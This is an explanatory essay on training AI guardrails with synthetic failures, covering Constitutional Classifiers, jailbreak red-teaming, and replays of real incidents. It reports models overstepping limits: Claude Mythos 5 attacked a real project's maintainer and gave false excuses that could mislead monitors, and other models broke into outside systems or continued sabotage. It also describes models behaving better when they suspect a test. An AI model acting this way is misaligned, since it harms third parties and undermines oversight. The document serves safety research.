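In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Software then produces more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreak techniques, and another model invents new attacks. Engineers can cover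 a new danger by adding it to the list and generating more examples before anyone has caused that kind of harm.

One classifier reads the user's question. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

Human testers later found attacks that looked harmless to a classifier reading only the question or only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a classifier that reads both together. In the final version, a first check that takes very little computing uses the chatbot's internal activity and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. This version needs about one-fortieth of the computing of the first combined classifier, partly because its underlying models are newer.

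The published results come from three versions of the system:

| | 2025 prototype | 2025 improved version | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic jailbreaks that succeeded | — | Under 5%, compared with 86% without classifiers | — |
| Human testers | Over 3,000 hours, no universal jailbreak | — | 1,736 hours, no universal jailbreak, one high-risk weakness |
| Live traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% flagged |
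| Added computing cost | — | 23.7% | 3.5% of the cost of the earlier design |

No 2025 version did well on every measure. The testers attacked a prototype that refused nearly half of ordinary requests, which would have made it unusable. The improved version was practical, but it covered only chemical weapons, and the evidence that it resists jailbreaks comes from synthetic tests.

The evidence for the 2026 successor is better because people attacked the same system that Anthropic ran in shadow mode on live traffic for a month. The system flagged 0.05% of that traffic, which is an upper limit on the share wrongly flagged, since some of those requests may have deserved a refusal. The improvement since 2025 is smaller than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of live traffic.

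The human tests also don't settle whether the new system is more robust. Testers found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 attempts on it, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the earlier design. If the two were equally robust and every attempt were independent, the new one would do at least this well about 15% of the time. Paid testers can also miss weaknesses that specialists find. Experts outside the testing program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that had withstood the program's testers, though this took substantial effort.

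Neither paper reports how many harmful answers got through in live use. Anthropic can estimate wrongful refusals from ordinary traffic, where harmless requests are plentiful. But real attacks are rare and unlabeled, so its estimates of recall depend on synthetic attacks and paid testers.

### Whether the skill carries over

No published study appears to have trained a guardrail on invented failures and then measured its recall on both new invented failures and failures from ordinary use. The closest evidence for Constitutional Classifiers comes from human testers' prompts. In a sample of these, about 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% succeeded once the prototype's classifiers were added. On synthetic attacks, the improved version cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. Each version therefore stopped roughly 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have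 worked. The similar results are encouraging, but they come from different versions, and the testers were trying to win a bounty rather than build a weapon.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. Auto mode missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of invented data thefts, although these are different kinds of failure. In baggage screening, a detector trained only on projected threats did worse than one trained on real images.

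Guardrail developers acknowledge the problem. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, calls it the "sim-to-real gap" and warns that synthetic data may lack the complexity and noise of real data. *UniGuard* (2026), which trains a guardrail partly on synthetic agent sessions, cautions that good benchmark scores do not guarantee safety in real use.

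### Why invented failures differ from real ones

A generator produces only the failures that its designers list or that its model happens to generate. The first Constitutional Classifiers were trained on a wide range of invented attacks, but people still found kinds of attack that they missed. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open-source language models as generators to try to widen the range. This should add variety, but the models all work from the same definitions of risk and were probably trained on much of the same text, so they may leave out the same failures.

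Invented failures may also have a telltale style, like the traces that an inserted threat can leave in an X-ray image. AuraGen makes harmful plans by editing harmless ones, so a guardrail trained on them could learn to detect signs of editing rather than harm. Engineers could test for this by having the generator also make harmless edits and checking whether the guardrail flags them.

SingGuard-NSFA pairs each risky example with a harmless one that has similar wording, which makes style a less useful clue. *Fence* (2026) has one model write examples while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and the second model's reasons help improve the first. But the second model needs real failures for comparison, and if it has only a few, it can make the invented ones resemble those few but not the kinds nobody has recorded.

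Training sets also contain far too many failures. Four out of five plans in the preferred training mix for Safiron were harmful. Suppose a guardrail's probabilities are correct for that mix, but only one real plan in 10,000 is harmful. The odds of harm were 4 to 1 in training and are 1 to 9,999 in use, so engineers should divide the guardrail's odds by about 40,000. A plan rated 99.9% likely to be harmful then has only about a 2.4% chance of it. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, Safiron's benchmark results would mean about 690 false alarms for every failure it caught.

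This is the easiest difference to correct, because engineers can set the alarm threshold using real traffic, which is nearly all harmless. Sharma and colleagues set theirs partly on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. But a higher threshold also lowers recall, and engineers need real failures to measure by how much.

The labels can be wrong in the same way as the examples. AuraGen labels each plan by the risk that the generator was told to insert, so the label depends on what the generator treats as harmful. Suppose the generator treats deleting old backups as routine tidying, but such deletions make up 10% of real failures. It will include them in harmless plans, and the guardrail will learn to let them through. If the same generator writes the test, the guardrail can get a perfect score while missing that 10%. Other researchers may inherit such mistakes when they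 reuse the data. *DRAFT* (2026), a later paper on agent safety, includes AuraGen's examples among its datasets.

Ilin and colleagues treat all generated labels as unreliable and clean them before training. Human review of the test set also helps, and Pre-Exec Bench included it. But keeping only the plans that all three reviewers approved would remove many ambiguous cases. Guardrails may fail most often on those cases, as auto mode did when it misjudged what users had consented to.

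Automatic grading adds its own errors. Anthropic's 2025 tests used a language model to judge whether an answer contained enough harmful detail to count as a jailbreak. The most successful testers mainly exploited this grader, for example by getting very long answers that scored well without being very useful. These errors made the classifiers look weaker than they were, but a grader that missed harmful answers would make them look stronger.

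### Replaying real incidents

Developers can also replay real incidents, as Anthropic did with Claude Code sessions that had gone wrong. Replays keep details that invented examples might lack, but there are few serious incidents to use. In 2026, after discovering that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. That is about one in 120 million transcripts, although the search may have missed some, as an earlier one had.

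In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The model had internet access, and the project's maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

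Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for UK AISI. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and had several models continue from it. A simulator generated the response to each command, so nothing reached the real internet.

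The researchers could also change one part of the summary at a time to see its effect. When they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, Mythos 5 kept attacking. Yet when they asked the model directly about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, so questions alone would not have revealed the failure.

In the replay, Mythos 5 also often justified its actions by claiming, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. A guardrail needs to recognize such excuses, which Järviniemi and colleagues warn can mislead a monitor. Anthropic had concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made the conduct seem acceptable. AuraGen's plans are lists of actions, so training on them doesn't teach a guardrail to recognize excuses.

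To cover more than one situation, the researchers had software write 100 new scenarios modeled on the incident. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for office agents, similarly adapts public incidents and enforcement cases to fictional companies and people. The basic failure in such tests is real, but a generator again invents the new details.

### When a model recognizes the test

In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of the attack in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in at most 1%. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, and the later models mentioned this much more often. In the replay, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also seemed more aware that it might be in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos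 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Suppose that a newer model would attack in 60% of the runs where it suspects nothing and in none where it suspects a test. For suspicion to explain the whole improvement, bringing the overall attack rate down to 1%, the model would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs. If it suspected one in only half of them, it would still attack in 30% of all runs.

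Researchers can count only the suspicions that a model writes down, so the true number may be higher. When they asked Mythos 5 afterward about its purpose, it called the exercise a test of its conduct in 45% of its answers, though the question may have prompted some of those.

Models can also behave well in a test for other reasons. UK AISI found no sabotage when it tested whether three earlier Anthropic models would undermine safety research, but noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In later tests, the institute had models continue work in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI advised caution about these results because models are getting better at recognizing tests.

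Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the final step in 32% of the 100 scenarios, compared with 7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that the newer model behaved worse. But in 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the responses to its commands were fabricated. A model that believes nothing is real may do things it otherwise wouldn't, so the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay.

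Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had described a real person as simulated.

When a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the test gives guardrail developers no failures to train on, although the model might still fail in real work. A successful monitor creates the same shortage. More realistic simulations could help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) produced simulated runs that the models they tested could not reliably tell from real use.
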